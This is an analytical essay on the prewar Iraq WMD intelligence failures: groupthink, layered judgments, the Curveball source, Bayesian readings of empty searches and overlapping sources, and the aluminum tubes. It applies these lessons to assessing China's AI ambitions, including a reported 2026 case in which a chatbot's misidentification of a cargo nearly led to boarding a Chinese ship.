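The Senate committee blamed "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way members of a group shift their opinions toward what they take to be the consensus. The agencies had procedures for challenging their assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate or a "red team" to argue the other side. The committee found that they had used none of these to test whether Iraq had active programs. They also skipped the usual review of the draft by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the Estimate thought such experts would only have agreed with the draft, telling the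 committee that "all you could have called in is an amen chorus".

The committee saw the same habit during its own inquiry. In late October 2003 it asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted their prewar judgments. They replied in early November that they were working on the request and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting those judgments. The contradictory material arrived at the end of the month. Jervis finds the delay unsurprising, because an agency has no simple way to search its files for things that did not happen.

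Jervis nevertheless rejects the diagnosis of groupthink in its strict form. Janis was writing about small, close-knit groups whose members want one another's approval. On Iraq, individuals working alone and large groups with changing members did much of the work, and they argued fiercely about the aluminum tubes and the drones. Jervis accepts that a shared belief made everyone more confident. But people often agree because the evidence is good, and he suspects that successful estimates involve just as much agreement as failed ones. The inquiries could not test this because they looked only at a failure. It is more useful to check whether the people who agree reached their conclusion independently, because agreement among analysts who all relied on the same report adds no evidence beyond that report.

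The committee's finding about "layering" is easier to test. Layering means building a judgment on earlier judgments without carrying forward their uncertainty. The agencies claimed that Iraq was making chemical agents again and had added much of its stockpile over the previous year. That claim depended largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. That judgment depended largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons. Jervis points out that Iraq might well have sent such trucks to conventional ammunition sites, since those are also dangerous. And if Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons, it would have needed some other use for the trucks.

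Suppose there was an 80% chance that the trucks meant chemical weapons were present, an 80% chance that, if so, Iraq was moving them, and an 80% chance that, if it was moving them, some were newly made. Each step is likely, but the probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Iraq might still have been making new weapons if one of the steps was wrong, but analysts would have needed other evidence for it. An agency can guard against layering fairly simply, by listing under each judgment the earlier ones it depends on. If someone later finds an innocent use for the trucks, everyone can see which conclusions are in doubt.

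### Plausibility in place of evidence

Jervis thinks analysts believed Iraq had banned weapons mainly because it made sense for Saddam to have them. He had wanted them before and had used chemical weapons effectively. He had money and skilled technicians, and he seemed to have no other reason to obstruct the inspectors. Analysts read each new report against that background. When Iraqi officers were overheard ordering bases to remove all traces of banned weapons, Americans took this as a sign of continuing concealment, though Iraq might have been trying to show that it had given the weapons up. Jervis notes that analysts would have drawn very different conclusions from the same messages if they had come from Canada, and would have been right to do so.

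The dissenters also relied on plausibility. INR doubted that Iraq was seriously trying to buy uranium from Niger because it thought Iraq would not risk a deal that others were bound to discover. CIA analysts correctly rejected the idea of a close partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda because it did not fit their view of what the regime wanted. Jervis complains that analysts did not notice how much of their confidence came from this kind of reasoning rather than from the reports, so they could not warn policymakers about it.

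Analysts also counted their prior belief twice. An ambiguous report looked suspicious because they already suspected Iraq, and they then treated it as new evidence. Suppose five reports arrive, each equally probable whether or not Iraq has weapons. The reports are not evidence either way, so an analyst who starts out 80% sure that Iraq has weapons should still be 80% sure after reading them. But if suspicion makes each report seem twice as probable with weapons as without, the odds double five times, from 4 to 1 to 128 to 1, and the analyst ends up more than 99% sure.

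Jervis concludes that careful analysts would still have been wrong. They would have judged that Iraq probably had active programs and a small stockpile of chemical and perhaps biological weapons, while acknowledging wide uncertainty and explaining that much of the case came from Iraq's past behavior. He does not think they could responsibly have concluded that the programs had ended.

Some critics find this too generous. Jervis argues that even the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had the weapons, which suggests that the belief did not depend on political pressure in Washington. Thomas Powers, replying to Jervis in The New York Review of Books, denies that Russia, France, Canada and Germany shared the American view. He thinks the size and convenience of the error suggest that the White House was responsible.

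Carnegie judged that before 2002 the agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear program, even though the surprises of 1991 and 1995 were already well known. Prior belief alone therefore cannot explain why the nuclear judgment hardened. Jervis attributes the change partly to a mistaken analysis of the aluminum tubes that began in 2001. That seems reasonable, but it means the account based on plausibility works better for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

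### What an empty search is worth

Analysts knew they were not seeing a full weapons program and attributed this to Iraqi deception. They had some reason to suspect this, since Iraqi officials had carried records out of the back door while inspectors arrived at the front, and the Soviet Union, which had hidden its own biological weapons program from the West, had trained them. But analysts treated deception as a fact and did not ask what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide. According to a CIA memo that Jervis quotes, "years of fruitless searches" for biological production units "indicate they are well hidden".

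An empty search should lower an analyst's belief in a weapons program less if a real program was likely to escape the search. Suppose an analyst starts out 80% sure that Iraq has a program, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a real program would escape the search 30% of the time. If there is no program, the search is certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.3, so the odds fall to 1.2 to 1 and the probability to about 55%. If the analyst instead assumes that Iraq hides things so well that a real program would escape 95% of the time, the odds fall only to 3.8 to 1, and the probability is still about 79%.

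The table extends this to several searches, assuming that each has an independent chance of finding a real program. In the last row, the analyst does not know how good Iraq is at hiding and initially considers the 30% and 95% figures equally likely.

| Chance that a real program escapes one search | After 1 empty search | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 26% | 1% |
| 95% | 79% | 78% | 76% |
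| Either 30% or 95% | 71% | 66% | 61% |

The analyst in the last row learns from each failed search that a program is less likely to exist and that, if one does exist, it is more likely to be well hidden. After two failed searches, there is a 91% chance that a program is well hidden if it exists. The writer of the CIA memo was right that fruitless searches suggest any program is well hidden, but left out that they also make a program less likely to exist.

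An analyst who thinks an empty search means almost nothing should also admit that the search had almost no chance of success. If the analyst was 80% sure that the weapons existed and thought a search would miss them 95% of the time, the chance of finding anything was 4%. Asking for that figure before the search would make it harder to invent a high miss rate afterwards. Many analysts dismissed the UN inspectors' empty searches in 2002 and 2003 because they believed Iraq was fooling the inspectors, which they could have said before the inspections began.

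Analysts could also have listed what a real program would need. Jervis mentions centrifuge parts other than the tubes, which Iraq did not seem to be buying, and safety equipment for mobile biological laboratories, which nobody had seen. The agencies tried hard to question Iraqi scientists around the world but learned very little from them. The scientists might have been lying, or might have known nothing about a secret network, but needing either explanation should have made the theory somewhat less credible.

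The way an agency asks for information can also affect the answers it gets. During the Second World War, British intelligence heard early rumors of a new German weapon and worded its questions neutrally so that people would not just report what they thought it wanted to hear. In early 2002 the CIA told its people around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons programs, apparently without taking that precaution.

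### Why a disarmed state behaved as if it were guilty

After the invasion, investigators studied captured records and interviewed the people who had run the regime. They found that Iraq had several reasons unrelated to hidden weapons for behaving suspiciously.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the trap that Iraq's leaders had made for themselves. Continuing to deny past programs would keep the sanctions in place, but admitting more would prove that they had been lying and probably wouldn't end the sanctions either. The leaders also couldn't be sure that subordinates were following orders, which economists call a principal-agent problem. According to a Belfer Center seminar summary, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Saddam ordered officials to cooperate fully with the inspectors in August 1995, the same month as the defection that convinced foreign governments of Iraq's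 dishonesty. The officials went on acting as though they had something to hide.

Duelfer's report and a parallel study by Woods and colleagues, both of which Jervis discusses, put more weight on Saddam himself. He wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons, but he also tried to persuade the UN that he did not, so that it would lift sanctions. He never resolved the contradiction. He also worried that unrestricted inspections would help the United States find and kill him.

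Some of Iraq's other reasons for secrecy would have sounded absurd before the war. Iraqi scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his reaction. Officials held back documents about chemical attacks on Iran in case somebody used them in a lawsuit. By late 2002 Saddam had convinced himself that the United States would not invade, since it already had the military presence in the region that he thought it wanted. Steve Coll's history *The Achilles Trap* (2024), which draws on Saddam's recordings, adds that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no weapons. If so, he had little reason to think more openness would help.

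These accounts differ over how much Saddam intended. Duelfer describes him as partly bluffing, while Braut-Hegghammer puts more emphasis on a divided and frightened bureaucracy. Both could be true of different officials in different years. Under either explanation, an Iraq without weapons was quite likely to obstruct inspectors, so the obstruction was much weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed.

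Jervis doubts that anybody would have believed the true story if an analyst had written it down in 2002. He may be right, but analysts did not need to guess the details about the anthrax and the palace. They only needed to assign some probability to Iraq having disarmed and behaving strangely for reasons they did not know. The presidential commission complained that they had not considered this possibility at all.

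### Testing the remedy that agencies teach

American and British intelligence manuals recommend a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks.

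Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had on average about 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training in the technique and were told to use it. The others could work however they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the tribes' shares of the population and 12 facts about him. The analysts also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. The most probable tribe was the Conda, at 46%, although it was only the second largest.

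| | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The last row leaves out nine untrained analysts whose working the researchers could not check in this way. Random guessing would have picked the right tribe a quarter of the time, so neither group did very well. The training made analysts think about which facts were informative, but it gave them no way to use the population shares, which were the prior probabilities in this problem, and most ignored those figures. Only five of the 25 followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each tribe. The experiment therefore tested the technique as analysts use it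 in practice, and following it more closely might produce better or worse results. The sample was also so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Other experiments have been no more encouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier test with 24 people in which the technique reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. The version that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias in an experiment that used a scenario adapted from the prewar intelligence on Iraq. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also reports no evidence that the technique improves judgments of probability.

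Simple arithmetic worked better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) adjusted the same 50 analysts' probabilities so that each person's added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. It would have helped much less with Iraq, where nearly everyone made the same mistake.

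The technique has a further weakness in a case like Iraq. An analyst who believes the rival is skilled at deception will mark an empty search as consistent with a hidden program, because a search would miss a well-hidden program. The analyst will treat denials and missing documents the same way. The table would then contain almost no evidence that the weapons did not exist, even if there was little evidence that they did. Before filling it in, analysts would have to decide how likely a real program was to escape notice, and the technique does not tell them how.

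### Beliefs about China's aims

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before anyone else. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered hardly any evidence of this.

Part of the dispute is about whether to judge by the aims of Chinese companies or of the Chinese state. Some company founders say openly that they want to build AGI, which is evidence of their companies' aims but doesn't show that the state has a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. INR drew a similar distinction in 2002 between a limited effort to preserve nuclear skills and a comprehensive drive for a bomb.

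Nearly two years later, CNAS examined four interpretations of China's intentions and found some truth in each. It concluded that AGI was a rising priority in Beijing but might never become the guiding aim of China's AI community. An analyst who accepts this conclusion should not start out close to certain in either direction. It is also possible, on this reading, that the commission's claim was weak in 2024 and has become more accurate since, so analysts should record when they formed their beliefs about China and on what evidence.

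They should also work out which evidence would separate the possibilities. China might be running a state race to AGI, its companies might be pursuing AGI on their own initiative, or the country might mainly want useful AI throughout its economy. All three would require a lot of chips and data centers, so another large data center does little to distinguish them. It would be more informative if the government took chips from profitable companies and gave them to a single closed project with nothing to sell. American analysts may be tempted to assume that Chinese leaders want what Silicon Valley wants, just as analysts in 2002 assumed that Saddam would weigh his interests much as they would have in his place.

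The starting point differs importantly from Iraq's because Iraq had built banned weapons and lied about them, whereas China has no comparable history of concealing a finished AGI. That could change suddenly if a Chinese laboratory released a model far better than the agencies had predicted. The agencies would then have good reason to raise their estimates of what else the laboratory might have. They would also be tempted, as they were after 1991, to assume from then on that they were seeing only a fraction of the whole.

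### When secrecy is ordinary

Before the war, analysts argued that Iraq would not use front companies to buy equipment unless it wanted the equipment for weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that they had ignored Iraq's habit of buying legitimate goods through front companies too. Iraq had reasons to do this, because the UN often refused items that had possible weapons uses, its procedures were slow, and hidden deals made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a cut.

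A Chinese AI company has at least as many ordinary reasons for secrecy. It does not want competitors to learn its training methods or how many chips it has. American export controls give it a reason to buy chips through intermediaries, even if it only wants to run a shopping assistant. It may also fear foreign spies, with some reason, since CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A company that read this recommendation would probably tighten its security whether or not it was close to AGI.

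Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of danger unless dangerous laboratories are noticeably more secretive than the rest. Analysts can check this against American companies, whose purposes they understand much better. For example, public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models were typically too high, according to the company's own figures. Silence could lead people to overestimate a Chinese company's training runs in the same way.

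A change in a rival's secrecy may reveal more than the level of secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and concluded correctly that the Allies were working on a bomb. The silence was informative because physicists had published freely until shortly before. If a Chinese laboratory that normally published its methods suddenly stopped, analysts should take notice, but they would first have to rule out other explanations, such as a new commercial product, a stock market listing or a government order that applied to every company.

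The chance that a dangerous AI program would escape detection also depends on what makes it dangerous. A program that needed a huge new data center would be hard to hide from satellites, so failing to find one should considerably lower the estimated probability that the program exists. If the danger came from a better training method running on chips the laboratory already had, a satellite search would reveal almost nothing. An agency could measure how often it misses such work by asking analysts to assess American or allied laboratories from the outside and comparing their answers with the companies' records. If the analysts missed half of the large training runs, that rate would be a realistic starting point for interpreting a failure to find any in China.

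## Tracing reports to their sources

In the late 1990s American analysts thought that Iraq could have biological weapons, and by October 2002 they had concluded that it did. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that reports of mobile germ-weapon plants played a large part in this change, and that the agencies relied mainly on Curveball for those reports. No American intelligence officer questioned him before the war.

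### An engineer in Germany

Curveball's real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi. He had studied chemical engineering in Baghdad, and in November 1999 he flew to Munich on a tourist visa and asked for asylum. At first he said that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. After he reached a refugee center near Nuremberg, he said that he had graduated at the top of his class and then led a team that built mobile plants for making biological weapons.

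Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned Curveball from December 1999 to September 2001. Germany gave him asylum, and he had enough money not to need a job, so he had good reasons to keep talking. The BND refused to let the Americans interview him, saying he hated Americans, which seems to have been untrue. He spoke partly through an Arabic interpreter and partly in broken English and German. The BND wrote up his answers in German and sent them to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which translated them into English. Roughly 100 reports based on his answers reached Washington this way.

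One American, a doctor working for the Defense Department, did meet Curveball in Germany to take blood samples and look for traces of anthrax. Curveball turned up with a terrible hangover, and the doctor wondered whether he was an alcoholic.

The DIA never tried to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth, which the commission called "a major failure in operational tradecraft". A senior German intelligence official later said that the BND had made clear it could not verify his claims. The CIA's weapons analysts could not question him, so they could judge little more than whether his story made technical sense. According to the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, an American contractor drew the plants from Curveball's descriptions, and an independent laboratory judged the designs workable. But Curveball was a chemical engineer, and he might well have been able to describe workable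 equipment that nobody had built.

Analysts could check one part of Curveball's story against satellite pictures. He had identified a building at Djerf al Nadaf as a docking station for the mobile plants, but the pictures showed a wall that would have blocked the trucks. Analysts assumed that the wall was temporary. According to documents quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, British intelligence also noticed that pictures from 1997 contradicted his description of the site, and told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. UN inspectors who visited on February 9, 2003, found that the wall was permanent and that the building was a seed-processing warehouse.

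### Warnings that did not reach the speech

By then, the agencies had stated as fact in their key judgments that Iraq had mobile production plants, and Secretary of State Colin Powell had taken Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council. In his February 5 speech there, Powell held up a vial of powder and described how many people that much of a biological weapon could kill. His claim that Iraq had such weapons and the means to make them depended mainly on what the CIA had learned indirectly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive.

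Several CIA officers told the commission that they had tried to warn senior officials about Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. James Pavitt, who ran the agency's clandestine operations, told one officer that analysts should make the judgments about Curveball. Another officer warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and McLaughlin replied that he hoped it wasn't true. Around midnight before Powell's speech, an officer told Tenet by phone not to rely on Curveball. Tenet reportedly replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted.

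The senior officials remembered the warnings differently. Pavitt recalled knowing of "handling problems" but not that the biological case depended so heavily on one source. Tenet and McLaughlin did not recall the warnings. Tyler Drumheller, who had run the CIA's European division, insisted that everyone in the chain of command knew what was happening. All of these warnings were given in conversation, so an outsider can't easily tell who is right.

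In a later statement, McLaughlin denied knowing before the speech that any of the biological material probably came from a fabricator. He added that he and Powell's staff had spent much of their preparation removing material they thought unreliable, including a lot that policy officials had put in. If so, the reviewers were looking for bad evidence and still missed the worst of it. A list showing the original source of every claim, and whether any American had questioned that person, would have helped them more than another reading of the draft.

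In 2003, troops found trailers that some analysts took for the plants Curveball had described. But when Kay's searchers looked into his past after the invasion, they found that he had come last in his class, and in May 2004 the CIA formally concluded that he had made up his information. In February 2011 he told The Guardian that he had lied to help topple Saddam's regime and was proud of it.

### The other three witnesses

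Powell told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile plants or laboratories. One was Curveball. The others were a civil engineer, a source who had reported in the summer of 2002, and an Iraqi major who had defected.

The major came to the DIA in February 2002 through the Washington office of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmed Chalabi that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. In his only report, he said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Soon afterward the CIA's operations directorate and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator. In May the DIA issued a warning about him but did not withdraw his report, and analysts used it in the Estimate five months later.

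The civil engineer also provided a single report on the subject, which he retracted in October 2003. The remaining source seems to have passed on what others had told him.

Orton (2019), in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*, points out that both American inquiries rejected the idea that Chalabi had also sent Curveball, which many people later assumed. Curveball had a close relative in the Iraqi National Congress, but the Senate committee called the family connection a coincidence.

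In an article available from the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg suggests another way the stories could be related. In 1998, while seeking information from the Iraqi National Congress, the UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter told Chalabi of a suspicion that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. Chalabi could then have supplied informants who "confirmed" it, and an inspector's guess would have reached Washington as an eyewitness report. This is a conjecture, and it is more convincing for the major than for Curveball.

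### What three reports are worth

Two reports are independent if one being wrong would not make the other more likely to be wrong. Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent reports, but doing so with dependent reports counts the same evidence more than once.

An analyst who is 20% sure that Iraq has mobile plants might give each report a likelihood ratio of 3. Three independent reports would then multiply the odds by 27, from 1:4 to 27:4, and raise the probability to about 87%. If all three came from one person repeating himself, the second and third would add nothing, and the probability would rise only to about 43%.

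In practice, analysts often don't know whether their sources overlap. In the next table, each source has an assumed 60% chance of reporting the plants if they exist and a 20% chance if they don't, which gives the same ratio of 3.

| Chance that all three reports have one origin | Probability that the plants exist |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 43% |

In the second row, the chance of getting all three reports is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6³, or about 0.254, if the plants exist, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or about 0.027, if they don't. The ratio of the first figure to the second is about 9.4, compared with 27 for three independent reports. Even a small suspicion of a common origin weakens the evidence this much because three independent people would rarely make the same false claim, so if the claim is false, a shared origin is the most likely reason that they agree.

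### Forged letters and a chain of sources

The false claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger lasted as long as it did because nobody examined the evidence closely enough. Starting in October 2001, Italian intelligence sent the CIA reports of a deal, including what it said was the text of an agreement. A year later, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the deal. An INR analyst quickly suspected a forgery, but the IAEA did not expose them as forgeries until March 2003. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a minister who had left office in 1989.

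The earlier Italian reports turned out to be based on the same forgeries, so the documents did not confirm them. Britain maintained that it had other grounds for thinking Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and Lord Butler's committee accepted this.

Britain's claim that Iraq could have some of its weapons ready within 45 minutes had a different weakness. British intelligence trusted the agent who supplied it, but he was repeating what at least one other person had told him, and after the war British intelligence came to doubt the chain of people behind the report. An agent who honestly reports what he heard can still pass on a false claim. As with the layered judgments about the tanker trucks, each extra link makes the claim less likely to be right, even if every link is fairly trustworthy.

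An analyst could have caught the Niger forgery by checking it against a list of former ministers. Checking the 45-minute claim meant finding its original source, and checking Curveball meant questioning him and people who had known him in Baghdad. These checks need different skills and permissions, so an analyst can learn very little from a single "reliability" grade about what remains unchecked.

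### New rules for describing sources

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, and in 2007 directives from that office began requiring analysts to describe the quality and credibility of the information behind their judgments and to cite the reports they used. For an Estimate, the heads of the agencies that collected the intelligence must also submit formal assessments of the sources behind its most important judgments. Under that rule, someone at the DIA would have had to sign an assessment of Curveball.

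The 2007 Estimate on Iran is some evidence that the new procedures help. The agencies reversed their earlier position and judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in the fall of 2003. In 2015 the IAEA likewise concluded that Iran's coordinated effort took place before the end of 2003. But the agencies also had new intelligence on Iran, so it is hard to know how much the source reviews helped.

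A worse case came two years later, in December 2009, when a Jordanian doctor who the CIA hoped would lead it to al-Qaeda's leaders blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, and killed seven Americans working for the agency. No CIA officer had met him before that day. A Jordanian intelligence officer had voiced suspicions about him weeks earlier, but the CIA officer who heard them did not pass them on. The new rules governed what analysts wrote about sources, so they could not ensure that officers shared their doubts with each other.

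### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed on September 18 that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, two of CNN's four unnamed sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air.

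ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives more detail on how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

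Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called the operation off. CNN did not name the officials, and it is unclear what made them look. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was going, so there is no good basis for assuming the supposed components were on their way to Iran.

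Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. But their letter cites public reports, and according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the material they released does not independently establish what happened. Commentary such as Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) also relies on CNN. A reader could easily find the story in half a dozen places and think it well confirmed, although all of them rely on one article. CNN's four sources are stronger evidence than this repetition, but they could all have learned of the episode from the same internal briefing.

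If CNN's account is right, nobody lied, and the mistake lay in the chatbot's inference from the intercepts and the manifest, which may themselves have been accurate. Officers reading the finished report could not see this, because it looked like any other. If the report had included the manifest and marked the identification of the cargo as a chatbot's inference, they would have known what to check.

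Asking the chatbot again would have been a poor check, since it might well repeat its mistake. Two analysts in different agencies who consult the same model are not independent sources. Models from different companies can also share errors, because they learn from much of the same text.

The problem was foreseeable. Two years earlier, McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, had addressed AI and analytic standards in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024). Yet according to CNN, military and intelligence organizations still had no single standard for verifying AI-produced information. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). More staff might not have caught this report, but the military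 was adopting AI tools faster than it was building ways to check them.

### Witnesses to a rival's AI program

Suppose American analysts hear that a Chinese laboratory has a model that can do most of its own research. The report might come from several kinds of source.

| Source | What it could establish | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former employee | What the person's own team built or tested | The person may want asylum, a job or a reputation, and may know other teams' work only from gossip |
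| Leaked document | What someone inside the company wrote down | Someone may have forged it, or it may be a sales pitch to managers or investors |
| Intercepted message | What staff tell one another in private | Staff exaggerate to their bosses, and may suspect that someone is listening |
| Competitor's claim | What the competitor observed in its own systems | The competitor may gain from restrictions on its rival |

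A competitor can be a reliable source for one claim and a poor source for another. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of trying to use its chatbot to train competing systems. Anthropic is well placed to know this because it can see how customers use its products. It also warned that the technology could end up in military and surveillance programs, but that is a prediction about what other people will do. If a government agency repeated the accusation based on Anthropic's records, analysts would still have only one source.

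Witnesses to an AI program are in some ways easier to check than Curveball was. AI researchers change jobs, publish papers and attend conferences abroad, so an agency can often find former colleagues who know whether a person held a particular post. But these researchers read the same online rumors and talk to one another constantly, so several matching accounts may come from a single source. AI has also made it much easier to forge a convincing set of internal documents that names the right officials.

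An agency has to find out how each of two witnesses learned of a claim to show that they are independent. Two employees who have never met are not independent if both heard the claim from their chief executive at a company meeting. Two witnesses are much closer to independent if one ran the tests on the model and the other saw managers stop assigning research tasks to people. The case for independence is also stronger if both gave their accounts before the story appeared in the press.

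Two reports that share a mistake may have the same source. Teachers who find the same odd error in two exam papers suspect copying, and analysts should be similarly suspicious if two informants give the same wrong number of chips or misspell a project's name in the same way. Agreement on a correct detail that was never public is more reassuring, although one informant could still have told the other.

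Analysts may be unable to make these comparisons, because agencies hide their sources' identities even from colleagues. One engineer who talks to both the CIA and an allied service could appear in Washington under two code names. Someone with access to both files has to check for this before anyone counts the reports. If security rules prevent that check, analysts can use the table of overlapping sources to estimate roughly how much less confident they should be. If there is even a 10% chance that three witnesses are really one, an analyst who would have been 87% sure should be only 70% sure.

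## Interpreting equipment that has harmless and dangerous uses

Nobody in Washington could interview Curveball, but by the summer of 2001 American analysts had samples of aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Although they could measure the tubes and spin them in a laboratory, they spent the next year and a half arguing about what the tubes were for.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor, so fast that the heavier atoms gather near the wall. The gas nearer the center contains slightly more uranium-235, the lighter kind used in bombs, and thousands of machines working in sequence can enrich uranium enough for a weapon. A rotor has to be light and very strong, and so does the casing of a small artillery rocket.

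### Rotors or rockets

Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminum alloy called 7075-T6, each 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN rules barred it from importing such tubes for any purpose because they could have nuclear uses. On April 10, 2001, the CIA wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. It thought the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon but could not name one that matched. Within a month it had found a match in the 81 mm rockets that Iraq had been making from similar tubes since the 1980s and had told UN inspectors about.

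The CIA argued that the tubes resembled two old centrifuge designs, one by the American Jesse Beams and one by Gernot Zippe. The Estimate's chart comparing rotor dimensions left out Iraq's rockets. This table is based on a fuller version that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later drew up.

| Tube | Length | Inner diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sought by Iraq in 2001 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminum |
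| Iraqi rocket, declared in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Beams centrifuge | about 900 mm | 69.85 mm | 3.175 mm | Duraluminum |
| Zippe centrifuge (closest version) | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 1 mm | 2000-series aluminum |

The chart in the Estimate also listed the Zippe rotor's wall as up to 2.8 mm thick. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who said that none of his rotors had walls thicker than 1 mm. The Beams design had never got past the pilot stage. Iraq had dropped that design before the Gulf War in favor of better rotors made of steel and carbon fiber, and still had the drawings for the better ones.

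The CIA answered that Iraq had built aluminum rotors before without much foreign help, so under sanctions it might settle for what it could make. The agency also pointed to the tubes' tight tolerances, meaning how little each measurement could vary. American rocket engineers agreed that these were tighter than a rocket needed, but they called the tubes "perfectly usable" and said that inexperienced engineers often ask for more precision than necessary. Some of the tolerances were also two to five times looser than a rotor needed. To make rotors, Iraq would have had to machine down the thick walls, which would have ruined the smooth inner surface it was asking for.

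In its dissent to *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, INR gave three further reasons for thinking the tubes were more likely meant for rockets: the very large quantity, the way Iraq had tested them, and how little its buyers did to hide the purchases.

The Energy Department calculated that 10,000 to 20,000 tubes would be enough to make material for two bombs a year, but Iraq sometimes asked for more than 100,000. CIA analysts replied that Iraq habitually ordered extra to allow for rejects. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, thought 60,000 was too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. Its analyst did not know that Iraq had held 160,000 such tubes in 1989. Iraq made about 10,000 rockets a year, so 60,000 tubes would have lasted six years.

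Iraq had tested its tubes by filling them under pressure, which is routine for rocket casings. Engineers normally test rotors by spinning them.

The agencies treated both concealment and the lack of it as signs of a nuclear purpose. They wrote that Iraq had routed its orders through other countries to hide the buyer, as it had for its old nuclear program, but also that its agents had approached an unusual number of suppliers without their traditional caution.

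### Which tests could have settled it

The CIA hired contractors to spin the tubes. The Estimate reported a successful run at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and in January 2003 the agency announced that a tube had spun for two hours at 90,000, the working speed of a Zippe centrifuge. A corrected report in May described 31 tests, in which one tube had spun at 90,000 for 65 minutes without visible damage. Other tubes failed between 96,000 and 100,100. The Energy Department thought these results left too little margin for a machine that must run day and night for years. When Senate staff asked why the department had not been involved, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

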